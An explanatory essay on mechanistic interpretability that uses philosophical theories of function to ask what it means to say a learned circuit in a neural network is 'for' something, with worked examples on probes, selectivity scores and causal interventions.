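# Attributing functions and goals to learned circuits in neural networks

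## What a circuit is, and three questions to ask about it

An artificial neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into an output through a very large number of simple arithmetic steps. Engineers choose the network's layout and a training procedure, which adjusts the program's internal numbers until the outputs are good. Nobody decides what each internal part will do, and the field of mechanistic interpretability tries to find out what the parts do after training. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) describe the field's aim as understanding a network's mechanisms well enough to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve another practical goal such as controlling it.

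Much of this work consists of identifying parts of a network and giving them names such as "curve detector", "refusal direction" or "green feature". Such a name can mean several things at once, and the evidence for it may support only one of them.

### From input to output

A network does its arithmetic in layers. The input layer holds the raw data, such as the brightness of each pixel, the output layer holds the answer, and the hidden layers between them hold intermediate results. The beginner's guide *Build Your Own Neural Network From Scratch* (2026) illustrates this with an imagined network for classifying pictures of animals, in which one neuron stands for whiskers and another for antlers. This is a convenient starting point, but nobody assigns those meanings to neurons in a real network.

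A neuron multiplies each number from the previous layer by a weight, adds up the results and, in one common design, replaces a negative total with zero. The final number is the neuron's activation. For example, a neuron with weights 2 and −1 that receives the numbers 3 and 4 has an activation of 2 × 3 − 1 × 4 = 2. If it receives 1 and 4, the total is −2, so its activation is 0. Training sets the weights, which then stay fixed, but the network computes new activations for every input.

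Training runs the network on an example, measures how far the output is from the desired one, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. It repeats these steps an enormous number of times. The range of inputs it draws on is called the training distribution. The procedure does not test how the network behaves outside that range.

Language models mostly use a design known as the transformer, and Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, described it in a way that suits the study of its parts. The model cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each token a long list of numbers. That list is the start of a running sum, the residual stream. Every layer reads the sum as it stands, computes something from it and adds the result back in:

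stream after the layer = stream before the layer + the layer's output

The stream does no processing of its own. A final step turns it into a score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary, and tokens with higher logits are more likely to come next.

Attention layers alternate with layers of ordinary neurons, starting with attention. Each attention layer contains several attention heads, which work independently and in parallel, and each head carries information from one token's stream to another's. The neuron layers work on each token separately.

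Since the stream is a sum, a researcher can pick out exactly what one head added to it. Working out the effect of that addition is harder, because it can affect the final scores directly or through later layers that read it and compute something new. Information also stays in the stream until something removes it. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some neurons and heads remove information by reading it and writing its negative back.

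### Components, features and circuits

"Component" is the broadest of the terms. It covers any part of a network that a researcher can measure and change separately, such as a neuron, an attention head or a feature.

*Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata et al., 2020), an essay on the image-recognition network InceptionV1, defines features as directions, meaning weighted combinations of the neurons in a layer. The simplest case is a single neuron, but a single neuron can be a poor unit of analysis. One neuron in InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars, and Olah, Cammarata and colleagues found no shared property that would explain it. A popular explanation for such neurons is superposition, the hypothesis that networks represent more features than they have neurons by giving the features overlapping combinations of neurons (Bereska and Gavves, 2024, *Mechanistic Interpretability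 for AI Safety*).

Dictionary learning is a way to separate the overlapping features. Researchers train a small second network, often a sparse autoencoder, to rebuild the first network's activations as a sum of a few directions from a very long list, and they treat each direction as a candidate feature. The rebuilt activations lose some of the original information. Sharkey and colleagues report that when the language model GPT-4 ran on activations rebuilt from a list of 16 million directions, it predicted text only as well as a model trained with a tenth of the computing power.

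The word "feature" can also cause confusion because, as Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) point out in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, researchers use it both for something inside the network and for the thing outside that it stands for. A Golden Gate Bridge feature, for example, may be a direction in activation space or a property of a photograph. The first sense matters for circuits because only something inside the network has weights leading into and out of it.

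A circuit is a set of connected components that together perform part of the network's computation. Olah and colleagues traced one that detects curves in InceptionV1. Neurons in an early layer respond to lines and rough curves. The weights from an early curve neuron to a more selective one are strongly positive along the shape of a curve, so the later neuron becomes active when the pieces of a curve line up. Neurons in the next layer use its output to detect more complex shapes, such as circles and spirals.

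They also mention a long tail of smaller connections that this description leaves out, which raises the question of who decides where a circuit stops. Sharkey and colleagues hope for methods that would carve a network "at its joints". Williams and colleagues doubt that there is one correct way to divide it, and argue that a division is good if it helps people explain, predict and intervene. Either way, we can ask what a part does as long as we can measure it and change it.

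A heuristic is a learned tendency to respond to a kind of situation with a kind of action, and one or more circuits carry it out. The action can be as small as slightly raising the logit of one answer. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024), a study of language models, describes neurons that do this for a matching answer when the numbers in a prompt fit some pattern. On the prompt "226-68=", several such neurons each raise the logit of 158 a little, and the increases add up. The researchers sorted 91% of the top 3,200 neurons for each arithmetic operator into such heuristics. For most of the heuristics, disabling their neurons hurt accuracy more on prompts that fit the pattern than on other prompts. On this account, the model gets the right answer without any single part that does subtraction.

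"Downstream" means later in the chain of causes, whether inside the network or in the world. The logit for 158, the printed answer, and the payment somebody makes because of that answer are all downstream of those neurons.

### Watching the barometer and pushing the needle

Suppose that storms come on one day in ten, but on six in ten of the days when a barometer reads low. The barometer is a good predictor. Now somebody opens the case and pushes the needle down by hand. The chance of a storm stays at one in ten, because air pressure drives both the needle and the weather, and the needle drives nothing. (The example is an old one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Probabilistic Causation* takes it from a 1969 work by Jeffrey.)

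The computer scientist Judea Pearl uses a notation that keeps the two cases apart:

P(storm | reading = low) = 0.6

P(storm | do(reading = low)) = 0.1

The upper line gives the probability of a storm when someone observes a low reading, and the lower line gives the probability when someone sets the reading to low. In general, do(A = a) means setting A to the value a from outside, which cuts A off from whatever normally determines it and leaves every other mechanism unchanged. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* explains that an experimenter can act freely and still fail to meet these conditions. For example, someone who checks the air pressure and pushes the needle down only when the pressure is falling restores the original correlation between the reading and storms.

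In a network, A is the activation of a component. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) discusses a language model that refuses harmful requests. A researcher records the activations at some layer and finds that they predict refusal accurately. The layer may still not cause refusal, since an earlier layer may encode something that affects both the recorded activations and refusal, just as air pressure does in the earlier example. To test whether the layer has a causal effect, the researcher has to overwrite its activations and see whether the rate of refusal changes. Even a clear change shows only that this intervention alters refusal under the conditions tested. It remains open whether the layer is *the* mechanism of refusal, and whether the result would hold for a new method of getting round the model's safeguards.

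Networks are much easier to experiment on than the weather, because experimenters can set any activation to any value and rerun the same input as often as they like. Many common methods still involve only observation. Bereska and Gavves classify sparse autoencoders as observational, along with probes, which are small classifiers trained to detect a concept from the activations. They classify activation patching, which replaces an activation with one recorded on a different input, as interventional.

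### What "the green feature" leaves out

A researcher studying a network that sorts fruit on a conveyor belt might notice a component that is active whenever there is green in the picture, and label it the green feature. The label describes what makes the component active. A second question is what the component's activity changes. It might lower the score for "ripe", so that a gate sends the fruit to a storage bin. A third question is what the component is for. It might be for keeping unripe fruit out of the shops, with green serving only as a clue that the fruit is unripe.

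Real labels have the same gap. Olah and colleagues describe a family of neurons in InceptionV1 that they call high-low frequency detectors, which become active when one side of an image patch has fine detail and the other side is smooth. Later parts of the network use them to build more sophisticated boundary detectors. Olah and colleagues suggest that these neurons are useful as one of several heuristics for finding the edges of objects, especially where the background is out of focus. Someone who knew only the name would know what pattern activates the neurons, but could easily miss their connection to objects.

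Knowing what activates a component does not settle the direction of its effect. *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition* (Melander, Alaoui and colleagues, 2026) borrows two terms from neuroscience to separate these. A unit's receptive field is what it responds to, and its projective field is what it affects. In the image classifiers studied in the paper, a hidden unit's activation cannot go below zero, but its contribution to the answer can. A strongly active unit may therefore be pushing the network away from the answer it eventually gives, though someone who saw only the activation would probably assume that the unit supported that answer.

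Identifying a component's purpose takes a further step beyond identifying its effects, because every component has effects that nobody would call its purpose. If a worker drops a green glove on the belt, the green feature helps send the glove to the storage bin, but nobody would conclude that the feature is for sorting gloves. Philosophers have competing theories about what makes one effect the purpose.

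A claim about a component's purpose is partly a prediction about which of its observed regularities will carry over to new inputs. Researchers can test a component on only a finite set of inputs, and the network then receives others. Sharkey and colleagues ask that a description of a component give the causes of its activation or what follows from it, and preferably both. If researchers had both for every possible input, they could predict everything the component would do without mentioning purpose, and it seems they would not need to pick a theory, but nobody has such a description. Sharkey and colleagues make a similar point about whole systems when they argue that understanding a model's goals, or "less anthropomorphically" the mechanisms that determine its plans and actions, should help people predict its behaviour across a broad range of contexts.

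How well labels carry over is still uncertain. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), first released in 2024, reports that in the language model Claude 3 Sonnet, features the researchers had learned from text alone also worked on images. This is encouraging, but the paper calls it very preliminary and warns against inferring too much from it. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) still describes detecting failures on unfamiliar inputs as a significant challenge.

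Researchers can also predict a model's behavior well without knowing what its parts are for. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, trained hundreds of transformers on simple artificial tasks. A model could score perfectly on familiar inputs by following any of several rules, which gave different answers only on unfamiliar inputs. Attention patterns recorded on the familiar inputs predicted which rule each model would follow on the unfamiliar ones. When the researchers disabled such patterns, however, they found that a pattern could suppress the rule it predicted. Such a pattern is still useful for prediction, but an engineer who removed it to get rid of the rule would make the rule stronger.

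A circuit's purpose matters most when we want to correct the network's errors. Suppose the fruit sorter is given its first Granny Smith apples, which are green when ripe, and sends them all to storage. If the green feature is for detecting unripe fruit, it malfunctioned and needs repair. If it is for detecting colour, it worked correctly, and the fault is in the later part of the network that uses green as a sign of unripeness. The activations and effects are the same on either reading, but an engineer who picks the wrong reading may retrain a part that was working and leave the faulty part unchanged.

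## What it means for a part to have a function

Philosophers of biology debated what it means for a part to have a function long before the question arose for neural networks. A heart pumps blood and also makes a thumping noise. Almost everyone agrees that its function is to pump, but it is hard to say what makes this true. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Notions in Biology* (1996), most philosophers want an account that distinguishes functions from lucky accidents, shows what we explain when we name a function, and allows for malfunction, so that a damaged heart can fail to perform its function.

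Three other standard cases help to test the answers: a nose that holds up a pair of glasses, a soldier's belt buckle that stops a bullet, and a part that breaks and can no longer do what other parts of its kind do.

### Why the part is there

In a 1973 article, the philosopher Larry Wright proposed that the function of X is Z when two conditions hold:

1. X is there because it does Z.
2. Z is a consequence of X's being there.

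Pumping blood is the heart's function because it meets two conditions. Hearts are there because they pump blood, and the pumping happens because hearts are there. The noise a heart makes meets only the second condition, since hearts are not there because they make noise. Holding up glasses also meets only the second, since people would have noses even if they didn't wear glasses. A belt buckle that stopped a bullet helped its owner, but stopping bullets was not its function, because the buckle was there to fasten the belt.

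Godfrey-Smith (1993), in *Functions*, credits Wright's article with reorienting the whole debate, and describes much of the later work as refinement of its idea. The idea needed refining, since the word "because" covers too many cases. Roloff (2023), in *Populations of Neurons and Rocks?*, gives the example of the water cycle. Rain fills the sea, the sea evaporates, and the vapour falls as rain again. Each stage is there partly because of what earlier stages did, but nobody thinks that rain can malfunction.

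Wright's account also has trouble with broken parts. A stopped heart doesn't pump, so it fails the second condition, which requires pumping to result from the heart's being there. We could apply the conditions to hearts in general and let the stopped heart inherit the function of its kind, but then we need a way to tell which kind a part belongs to.

### How the part helps the whole

Cummins (1975), in *Functional Analysis*, denied that a part's function explains why it is there. A stone might fall from a ruined building, stick in a mosaic floor and cast a shadow that local people use for centuries to tell the time. Telling the time would then be the stone's function, but the stone would be there because it fell.

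What a function does explain, on this view, is how a larger system manages to do something. Cummins's definition, slightly simplified, goes like this:

A part of a system has a function relative to an analysis of how the system can do something. Relative to that analysis, the part's function is to do X if and only if the part can do X in the system and the analysis adequately explains the system's ability, partly by citing the part's ability to do X.

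Let s be the circulatory system, ψ the transport of oxygen and food, x the heart and φ pumping. Under the definition, the heart then has the function of pumping, which is the usual answer. A part can have a function even if the system would still work without it. Most people would live without their left kidney, but it still has the function of removing waste from the blood.

Philosophers call this the causal-role account, and its main weakness is that too many effects qualify as functions. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Role Theories of Functional Explanation* describes a bit of dirt that lodges in a pipe and happens to work as a one-way valve. The dirt helps to explain how the pipe controls the flow, so it seems to have a function. By the same reasoning, the heart has the function of making noise if we want to explain the body's noises.

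Cummins accepted that functions depend on what we are explaining, but added that some analyses are hardly worth giving. An analysis is worth more when the parts' abilities are much simpler than the system's, when they differ in kind from the system's, and when much of the explanation lies in how the parts work together. If we explain the noise of the circulatory system by adding up the noises of its parts, we learn very little, and there is little point in talking about functions.

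This account applies directly to a trained network because it doesn't depend on the network's history. The curve neurons in InceptionV1 multiply, add and pass on a number, and it takes a great deal of organisation to get from those operations to recognising objects. Cummins wanted an analysis to reveal this kind of organisation. The case is less clear for the arithmetic neurons that each slightly raise the logit of 158. Their contributions mostly just add up, so organisation explains less, and by Cummins's standard it is less appropriate to say that these neurons have functions.

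The account does not allow for malfunction. Condition (1) requires that the part be able to do its job, so a heart that can't pump doesn't have the function of pumping. Cummins was content with that result, but an engineer with a damaged network may not be. Dong and Piccinini's *Rethinking Biological Functions* describes a fix that Brandon Conley proposed in 2023, in which a part malfunctions when it fails to play the role that similar parts play in similar systems. A network with corrupted weights could be compared with an undamaged copy. The right comparison is less obvious for a network that was trained once and never copied, though other networks with the same design and training data might do.

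### Selection, with or without offspring

The selected-effects theory narrows Wright's question of why a part is there to the question of what it was selected for. On this theory, a trait's function is whatever natural selection, or some similar process, favoured it for. Zebras' stripes, for example, deter biting flies. Striped zebras left more offspring as a result, which helps explain why zebras have stripes now. Tourists also enjoy the stripes, but that isn't a function of the stripes because they weren't selected for it.

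Because a part's function comes from its history, a part can have a function it is unable to perform. Millikan's *In Defense of Proper Functions* treats this as an important fact. Paul Davies objected that if we classify hearts by what they do, something that cannot pump isn't a heart, and so cannot be a malfunctioning one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a reply from Ema Sullivan-Bissett, who also classifies traits by their structure.

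Roloff notes that a part can fail because it is malformed or because conditions are unfavourable. This distinction is useful for networks, whose parts don't wear out. When the fruit sorter sends ripe Granny Smiths to storage, the green feature hasn't changed since training. If its function is to detect unripe fruit, it is failing because the network wasn't trained on apples like these.

In traditional versions of the theory, only things that reproduce or get copied, or what such things produce, can have functions. In *A Generalized Selected Effects Theory of Function*, Garson (2016) argues that this restriction is arbitrary and proposes that a trait's function is the activity that led to its differential reproduction *or its differential retention* within a population. Retention means that one thing lasts while a rival does not. Synapses, the connections between brain cells, have no offspring,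 but some survive at the expense of others.

Garson's main example comes from experiments on kittens in the 1960s. If a kitten has one eye covered from birth, most cells in its visual cortex end up responding only to the other eye. But if both eyes are deprived of sight, the cells go on responding to both. So disuse alone doesn't remove the connections from a covered eye, and the active connections must be displacing them. Garson argues that the remaining connections have the function of carrying visual information because doing so allowed them to displace the others.

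Counting retention as a source of functions risks giving functions to things that have none. Soft rocks on a beach wear away and hard ones remain, but the hardness of a rock isn't for anything. Garson's first answer was that scattered rocks don't form a population, because no rock affects how long another lasts. The philosopher Karen Neander then offered the counterexample of a pile of rocks that grind against each other in the waves, and so do affect how long the others last. Garson replied that in a proper population most members affect most others, and measured this by dividing the number of pairs that interact by the number of possible pairs. In a pyramid of ten rocks, 18 of the 45 possible pairs touch, which gives 0.4. A group of synapses competing for one muscle fibre scores close to 1.

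Critics easily found counterexamples to Garson's earlier definition of a population. Roloff points out that in a pile of three rocks, every rock can touch every other, so the pile scores 1. Conley imagined rocks in a machine that shakes them until they have all collided. Peter Schulte argued that the rocks do not compete, since a hard rock gains nothing by wearing down a soft one. In a 2024 paper, Garson accepts much of this criticism and changes the definition. The members of a population must now be of the same type and must affect each other's prospects by using some common resource, as animals do at a water hole. Rocks in a shaker share no such resource. The new definition is better, though I would not be surprised by another counterexample.

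### Goals that differ from functions

Dong and Piccinini define functions by what traits do now. On their goal-contribution account, a function is a regular contribution that a type of trait makes to an organism's goals, which are survival, development, reproduction and helping others. Suppose a headache sends someone to the pharmacy just before a bomb destroys their office. The headache saved a life, but headaches don't do this regularly, so saving lives isn't their function. On this account, a new mutation that lets a bacterium digest a new sugar has a function at once, whereas on the selected-effects theory it has none until selection has acted on it.

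The four accounts give these results for the stock cases:

| Account | Heart's noise | Nose holding up glasses | Buckle stopping a bullet | Heart that cannot pump |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wright's conditions | Side effect | Accident | Accident | Unclear |
| Causal role | Function, if we are explaining the body's noises | Function, if we are explaining how people wear glasses | Function, if we are explaining how the soldier survived | Has lost its function |
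| Selected effects | Side effect | Accident | Accident, though the theory is meant for living things | Malfunctions |
| Goal contribution | Side effect, with a complication | Doubtful | Accident | Malfunctions |

The nose is a doubtful case for goal contribution because noses regularly hold up glasses, which help people see and so live longer. The heart raises a similar complication. Cummins mentions the objection, made against an earlier theory, that heart sounds help people survive because doctors use them in diagnosis.

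A neural network does not survive or reproduce, so anyone who applies this account to one must supply the goal. The goal could be low training error or whatever the network's owner wants, and a part may contribute to one but not the other.

A behaviour's function can also differ from the state it seems to aim at, so the function can't be inferred from that state alone. Wright's example was a freshwater plankton that moves up and down in the water during the day. In Wright's terms, the goal of this behaviour is to keep the light around the plankton constant, which experimenters can confirm with artificial lamps. Its function is to keep the oxygen supply constant, since oxygen normally varies with sunlight. An experimenter who moved the lamp could lead the plankton to water with the right amount of light but the wrong amount of oxygen.

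Wright's "goal" here is only a state that the behaviour steers towards. "Target" is a safer word, because the example doesn't show that plankton represent constant light and choose their movements accordingly. We can identify the target from the lamp experiment, but to identify the function we also need to know what the behaviour did for earlier plankton.

### Whether gradient descent selects

For a network, the corresponding history is its training. Training adjusts the weights by gradient descent, which some writers treat as a kind of selection. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) compares it to natural selection on the grounds that weight configurations are more likely to persist if they reduce prediction error. In *Evolution, Future of AI, and Singularity* (2025), the random initial weights serve as the variation, and gradient descent amplifies the useful patterns among them.

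The comparison skips a difference. Natural selection works on many variants at once, and an ordinary training run has one set of weights. At each step, the procedure changes every weight w by the same rule:

new w = old w − η × ∂L/∂w

Here L is the error on the current examples, ∂L/∂w is the rate at which the error would rise if w increased, and η is a small number that sets the step size. The update involves no competition between networks and no reproduction.

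An argument by Cummins shows why this matters less than it seems to. Mutations change an organism's genetic plan regardless of what the change will do. Natural selection, Cummins wrote, "cannot alter a plan, but it can trim the set". Cummins therefore denied that a part's usefulness explains why an organism has it. For example, some single-celled organisms have a contractile vacuole, a small pump that removes excess water. Their marine relatives have one too, though they have no excess water to remove.

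Gradient descent alters the plan itself, according to how each change would affect the error, and has no set of plans to trim. If a weight has risen from 0.1 to 0.8 because increases kept lowering the error, its effect on the error is part of why it is 0.8. Cummins's objection therefore doesn't apply to networks, and Wright's first condition fits them rather well.

Garson's theory is harder to satisfy. Garson holds that Hebb's rule, by which a connection between brain cells gets stronger when one often activates the other, creates no new functions on its own because it selects nothing. Gradient descent might seem to fail for the same reason, since it also adjusts connections without selecting among rivals. However, gradient descent responds to whether the cells' joint activity helped, while Hebb's rule strengthens the connection either way. Garson dropped the requirement of reproduction because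 retention could equally well separate function from accident, explain why a part is there and allow for malfunction. Someone could argue that gradient descent does these three things too and drop the requirement of a population of rivals, but would then need another way to exclude the water cycle.

There may also be something like a population inside the network. Take two components, A and B, with weights a and b, that feed a single output. The output should be 1, and A's weight counts double:

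output = 2a + b
L = ½ × (1 − 2a − b)²

Both weights start at zero. With small steps, a grows twice as fast as b, and training stops at a = 0.4 and b = 0.2, where the output is 0.8 + 0.2 = 1. If we remove A and train again, b grows to 1. The weight b stayed small in the first run because A removed most of the error. This resembles what happened in the kittens. Researchers could run a similar experiment on real networks by disabling one component throughout training and checking whether another grows in its place.

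Whether this meets Garson's 2024 definition depends on whether an error counts as a common resource. The error does run out as components use it. But both components survive, so one has only done better than the other. Nearly every weight in a network also affects the same error, which makes it hard to say where the population ends. Roloff raises this problem for brains, where a neuron's survival depends on its animal's survival, so it also competes with the neurons of rival animals.

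Developers sometimes select from a real population of networks, for example when they train ten and keep the best. This explains why we have that network but little about any one circuit in it, because the circuit was kept along with all the rest. Roloff likewise points out that retention in general selects whole individuals, with nearly all their properties.

Roloff prefers an older idea of Millikan's that doesn't require a population. The brain has a mechanism whose evolved function is to strengthen connections that lead to success. When it strengthens a connection that makes an octopus fight crabs, that connection acquires a *derived* function of causing the octopus to fight crabs. The idea applies easily to neural network training. Engineers built gradient descent, and kept using it, because it produces networks with low error, so a circuit it builds by lowering the error can derive a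 function from gradient descent. This seems the most secure basis for attributing functions to trained circuits, since it doesn't require finding rivals inside the network. The derived function depends on what lowered the error in training, which may differ from what the engineers hoped the circuit would do.

On any of these views, the fact that training produced a circuit doesn't show that all its effects are functions. When gradient descent changes weights in a way that lowers the error through one circuit, it can alter another as a side effect. To show that an effect was selected, researchers need evidence that it lowered the error while the circuit was forming, which they can't get from the finished network alone.

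### A circuit that training no longer needs

Suppose that the fruit sorter's first training photographs come from a shed with yellow lamps, and that a circuit forms which corrects for the tint. Halfway through training, the owner installs white lamps. The circuit is now inactive on every photograph. In a network whose neurons replace negative totals with zero, an inactive neuron also receives no corrections, so gradient descent leaves the circuit as it was. (Many developers add weight decay, which shrinks all weights slightly at every step and would gradually erase it.)

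Wright's conditions suggest that the circuit had a function and has lost it. It is there because it corrected the tint, but it no longer corrects anything.

On Cummins's account, whether the circuit has a function depends on what we want to explain. The circuit contributes nothing to sorting under white lamps, but the network can presumably still sort under yellow ones, and the circuit helps explain how. Cummins's own examples complicate this a little. Cummins thought that if freshwater organisms moved to the sea, we would probably say their vacuoles had lost their function, because the organisms would no longer exercise the ability to remove excess water. Pigeons' wings, by contrast, would keep the function of flight as long as pigeons flew, even if flying did them no good. The tint circuit is more like the vacuoles, though it would be more like the wings if it kept altering colours under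 white lamps to no benefit.

In the version of the selected-effects theory that Garson defends, a trait's function is what it was *recently* selected for. If training counts as selection, the circuit has a function if "recently" reaches back to the yellow lamps, and otherwise it has none. Critics object that this version leaves it too vague when traits gain and lose their functions, and that nobody can observe the selection that acted on extinct animals. Training is much easier to observe, because developers can save the weights at regular intervals and find the last point at which disabling the circuit would have raised the error, but they still have to decide how far back counts as recent.

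On the goal-contribution account, the circuit has no function now because it makes no regular contribution to anything. An owner who deleted it for that reason would save some computation and notice no difference until someone installed a yellow bulb.

Training could also put the circuit to a new use. *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors* (2024) illustrates this kind of change with Play-Doh, which its makers first sold as a wallpaper cleaner and which became a toy after children started playing with it. If the owner adds lemons to the conveyor belt, later layers might begin to use the tint circuit's output to recognise them. Training would then preserve the circuit because it helps to find lemons. The circuit's own weights might hardly change, and the new function would show up mainly in its outgoing connections.

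## What activation patterns show about a component, and what they cannot show

Training records could help show what a circuit was selected for, but most labels start from evidence that is much easier to collect. Researchers run the finished network on many inputs, record the activations, and note which inputs produce high activations. They don't need to change the network or know how it was trained.

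### Labelling a component from its activity

The simplest way to label a component is to look at its top-activating examples. A researcher runs the network on a large dataset, sorts the inputs by how strongly they activate the component, and looks for a pattern in the first ten or twenty. If they are all pictures of curves, the researcher labels the component a "curve detector". A sparse autoencoder can have millions of features, too many to inspect by hand, so researchers often give the top examples to a language model and ask it for a short label. The usual check, described in *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (2026), is whether the label predicts when the feature will be active on new text. A label can pass this check and still not identify the feature, because it may fit many other features equally well.

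A selectivity score puts a number on how strongly a component favours one class of input. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, used this one for image classifiers:

selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

Here μ_max is the component's average activation on the class that activates it most, and μ_rest is its average on all other classes. If a component in the fruit sorter averages 6 on limes and 2 on everything else, its selectivity is (6 − 2) / (6 + 2) = 0.5. A component equally active on every class scores 0, and one active on only one class scores 1. The score makes it easy to rank thousands of components, but it is too low for a component that carries a little information about every class.

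To build a probe, a researcher starts with a property of the input instead of a component. The researcher collects activations from some layer, marks which came from inputs with the property, and trains a small classifier to tell the two groups apart. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results, and predicts that the property is present if the total is above a threshold. If the probe classifies new inputs accurately, the property is *decodable* from that layer. Training a probe takes little compute because the network has already computed the activations and its weights don't change.

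### The argument from firing to purpose

A label like "green feature" can lead people through the following argument, often without their noticing. (A component "fires" when its activation is high.)

1. The component fires on X.
2. So it carries information about X.
3. So the network uses that information.
4. So the component is for X.

Each "so" can fail, and even the opening claim is harder to establish than it looks.

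In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) tested labels for neurons in the last layer of BERT, an early language model. In a set of questions from the website Quora, the sentences that most activated neuron 221 were questions about the meaning of songs. In Wikipedia text, the top sentences were about historical events and began with a date. In novels, they were about characters taking things out of briefcases and pockets.

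Many other neurons behaved similarly. Two people examined each of 87 sets of ten sentences, and both found a pattern in 80% of the sets that most activated a neuron, compared with 14% of random sets. The patterns were therefore mostly real, but they changed with the dataset, and each neuron had 2.5 different patterns on average. Random combinations of neurons also produced patterns 82% of the time. Bolukbasi and colleagues' main explanation is that BERT gives similar sentences similar activations, and that each dataset fills its own region of activation space. The most extreme sentences in any direction are therefore likely to be close together and share a topic, even if the direction itself has no meaning.

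Automatic labels have a similar weakness. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) checked 300 of the highest-scoring labels that GPT-4 had written for neurons in GPT-2 XL. The neurons fired on 64% of the test phrases that fitted their labels, and only 50% of the phrases that made them fire fitted the label. This was partly because each label's score came from just ten examples, five of them random. If a neuron fires only on "2000" but is labelled "the years 2000 and 2001", ten examples will almost never include "2001", so the mistake will usually go undetected.

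The way researchers pick a component can also mislead them. Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026), in *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, studied 17 language models. When they picked the neurons that best separated a concept from everything else, the separation was about three times weaker on new data in a typical model. They also looked for neurons that respond to the size of numbers. When they ranked neurons by how well a straight line fitted their activity, they found only neurons whose activity steadily rises or falls as the numbers grow. When they allowed for other shapes, they also found neurons in every model that peak at a middle value.

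### Firing without information

Suppose that a component really does fire on 90% of pictures with green in them. If it also fires on 90% of the other pictures, its firing is no clue to whether there is any green. A measure called information gain takes both figures into account, and *Where Do LLMs Retrieve Network Information?* (2026) uses it to rank neurons:

information gain = H(X) − H(X | activation)

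H(X) is the uncertainty, in bits, about whether X is present, and H(X | activation) is the average uncertainty that remains once we know the activation. The gain is the difference between them. If X is green and half the pictures contain it, H(X) is 1 bit. A component that fires on 90% of the pictures with green and 90% of those without leaves the uncertainty at 1 bit, so the gain is 0. If it fires on 90% of the green pictures and 10% of the others, about 0.47 bits remain and the gain is 0.53 bits.

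Many components can carry information in this sense about a property of the input, because the network computes every activation from the input. Some of that information is really about something else that correlates with the property. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that a probe for parts of speech may work by detecting how common each word is. It also warns that a powerful enough probe can score well by exploiting noise when the information is absent. *Before the Choice* (2026) traces the use of controls for this problem to a 2019 paper by Hewitt and Liang, who trained the same kind of probe on arbitrary labels to see how much worse it did.

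### A unit that predicts the output and does nothing

To see how a network can hold information without using it, take a network with one input, Z, and two units, A and B. The input drives both units equally, and the output depends only on B:

A = Z
B = Z
output = 3B + 0A

| Z | A | B | Output | Output with A set to 0 | Output with B set to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
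| 2 | 2 | 2 | 6 | 6 | 0 |

A correlates perfectly with the output, and a probe that multiplies A by 3 predicts the output without error. But setting A to zero does not change the output. A and B also have the same top-activating examples and the same selectivity, so we cannot tell which of them affects the output just by observing activations on these inputs.

As with the barometer, observing a value of A and setting A to that value can give different results. If the three values of Z are equally likely, the average output is 0 when we observe A = 0, and 3 when we set A to 0, written do(A = 0).

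A probe that reads both units doesn't show which one the network uses. It predicts the output perfectly as long as its two weights add up to 3, and a training method that penalizes large weights will set each to 1.5. Half of the probe's prediction then comes from a unit that the network doesn't use.

The removal test can also miss a component that the network uses. Suppose the output is three times the larger of A and B, and the two are equal. Setting either one to zero would change nothing, but setting both to zero would reduce the output to zero. Real features can overlap in this way. In a preliminary check for *Many Are My Names* (2026), removing one feature rarely changed the behaviour that the researchers already knew it was tied to. A null result from removing one component is therefore weak evidence that the network doesn't use it.

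### Decodable but unused

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) tried to remove all the decodable information about a property at once. They trained a linear probe to predict a grammatical property of words from BERT's last-layer activations, deleted the directions the probe relied on, and repeated this until new probes did barely better than guessing the most common answer. Then they measured how well BERT could still predict words. As a control, they deleted the same number of random directions.

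| Property | Probe accuracy | Word accuracy before | After deleting the property | After deleting random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech (12 types) | 92.3% | 94.1% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 94.0% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 94.0% | 94.3% | 93.9% |

Probes could find the phrase boundaries much better than the 59% expected from guessing, but deleting the boundaries did no harm. Across all six properties in the study, probe accuracy was almost unrelated to how much harm deletion did, though six is a small sample for a correlation. The result for phrase boundaries also depends on the task. In these runs, BERT could see the word it had to predict. When the researchers hid the word, deleting phrase starts and ends lowered accuracy by 0.8 and 1.5 percentage points, compared with about 0.3 and 0.4 for random directions, so BERT may make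 slight use of phrase boundaries when it cannot see the word.

The deletion method was crude. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) repeated part of the experiment. For a finer set of 45 parts of speech, the old method made 765 deletions in a space of 768 dimensions and left word accuracy at 15%. The same number of random deletions left it at 5%, so the damage was no evidence that BERT uses parts of speech. A newer method needed only 45 deletions and lowered accuracy from 94% to 65%. This is much better evidence that BERT uses them, because 45 random deletions had almost no effect.

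Dobrzeniecka and colleagues did not have the data to retest phrase boundaries. I would still trust the original result, because a method that deletes too much should cause too much damage, and deleting phrase boundaries caused none. That result covers only information that a linear probe can find.

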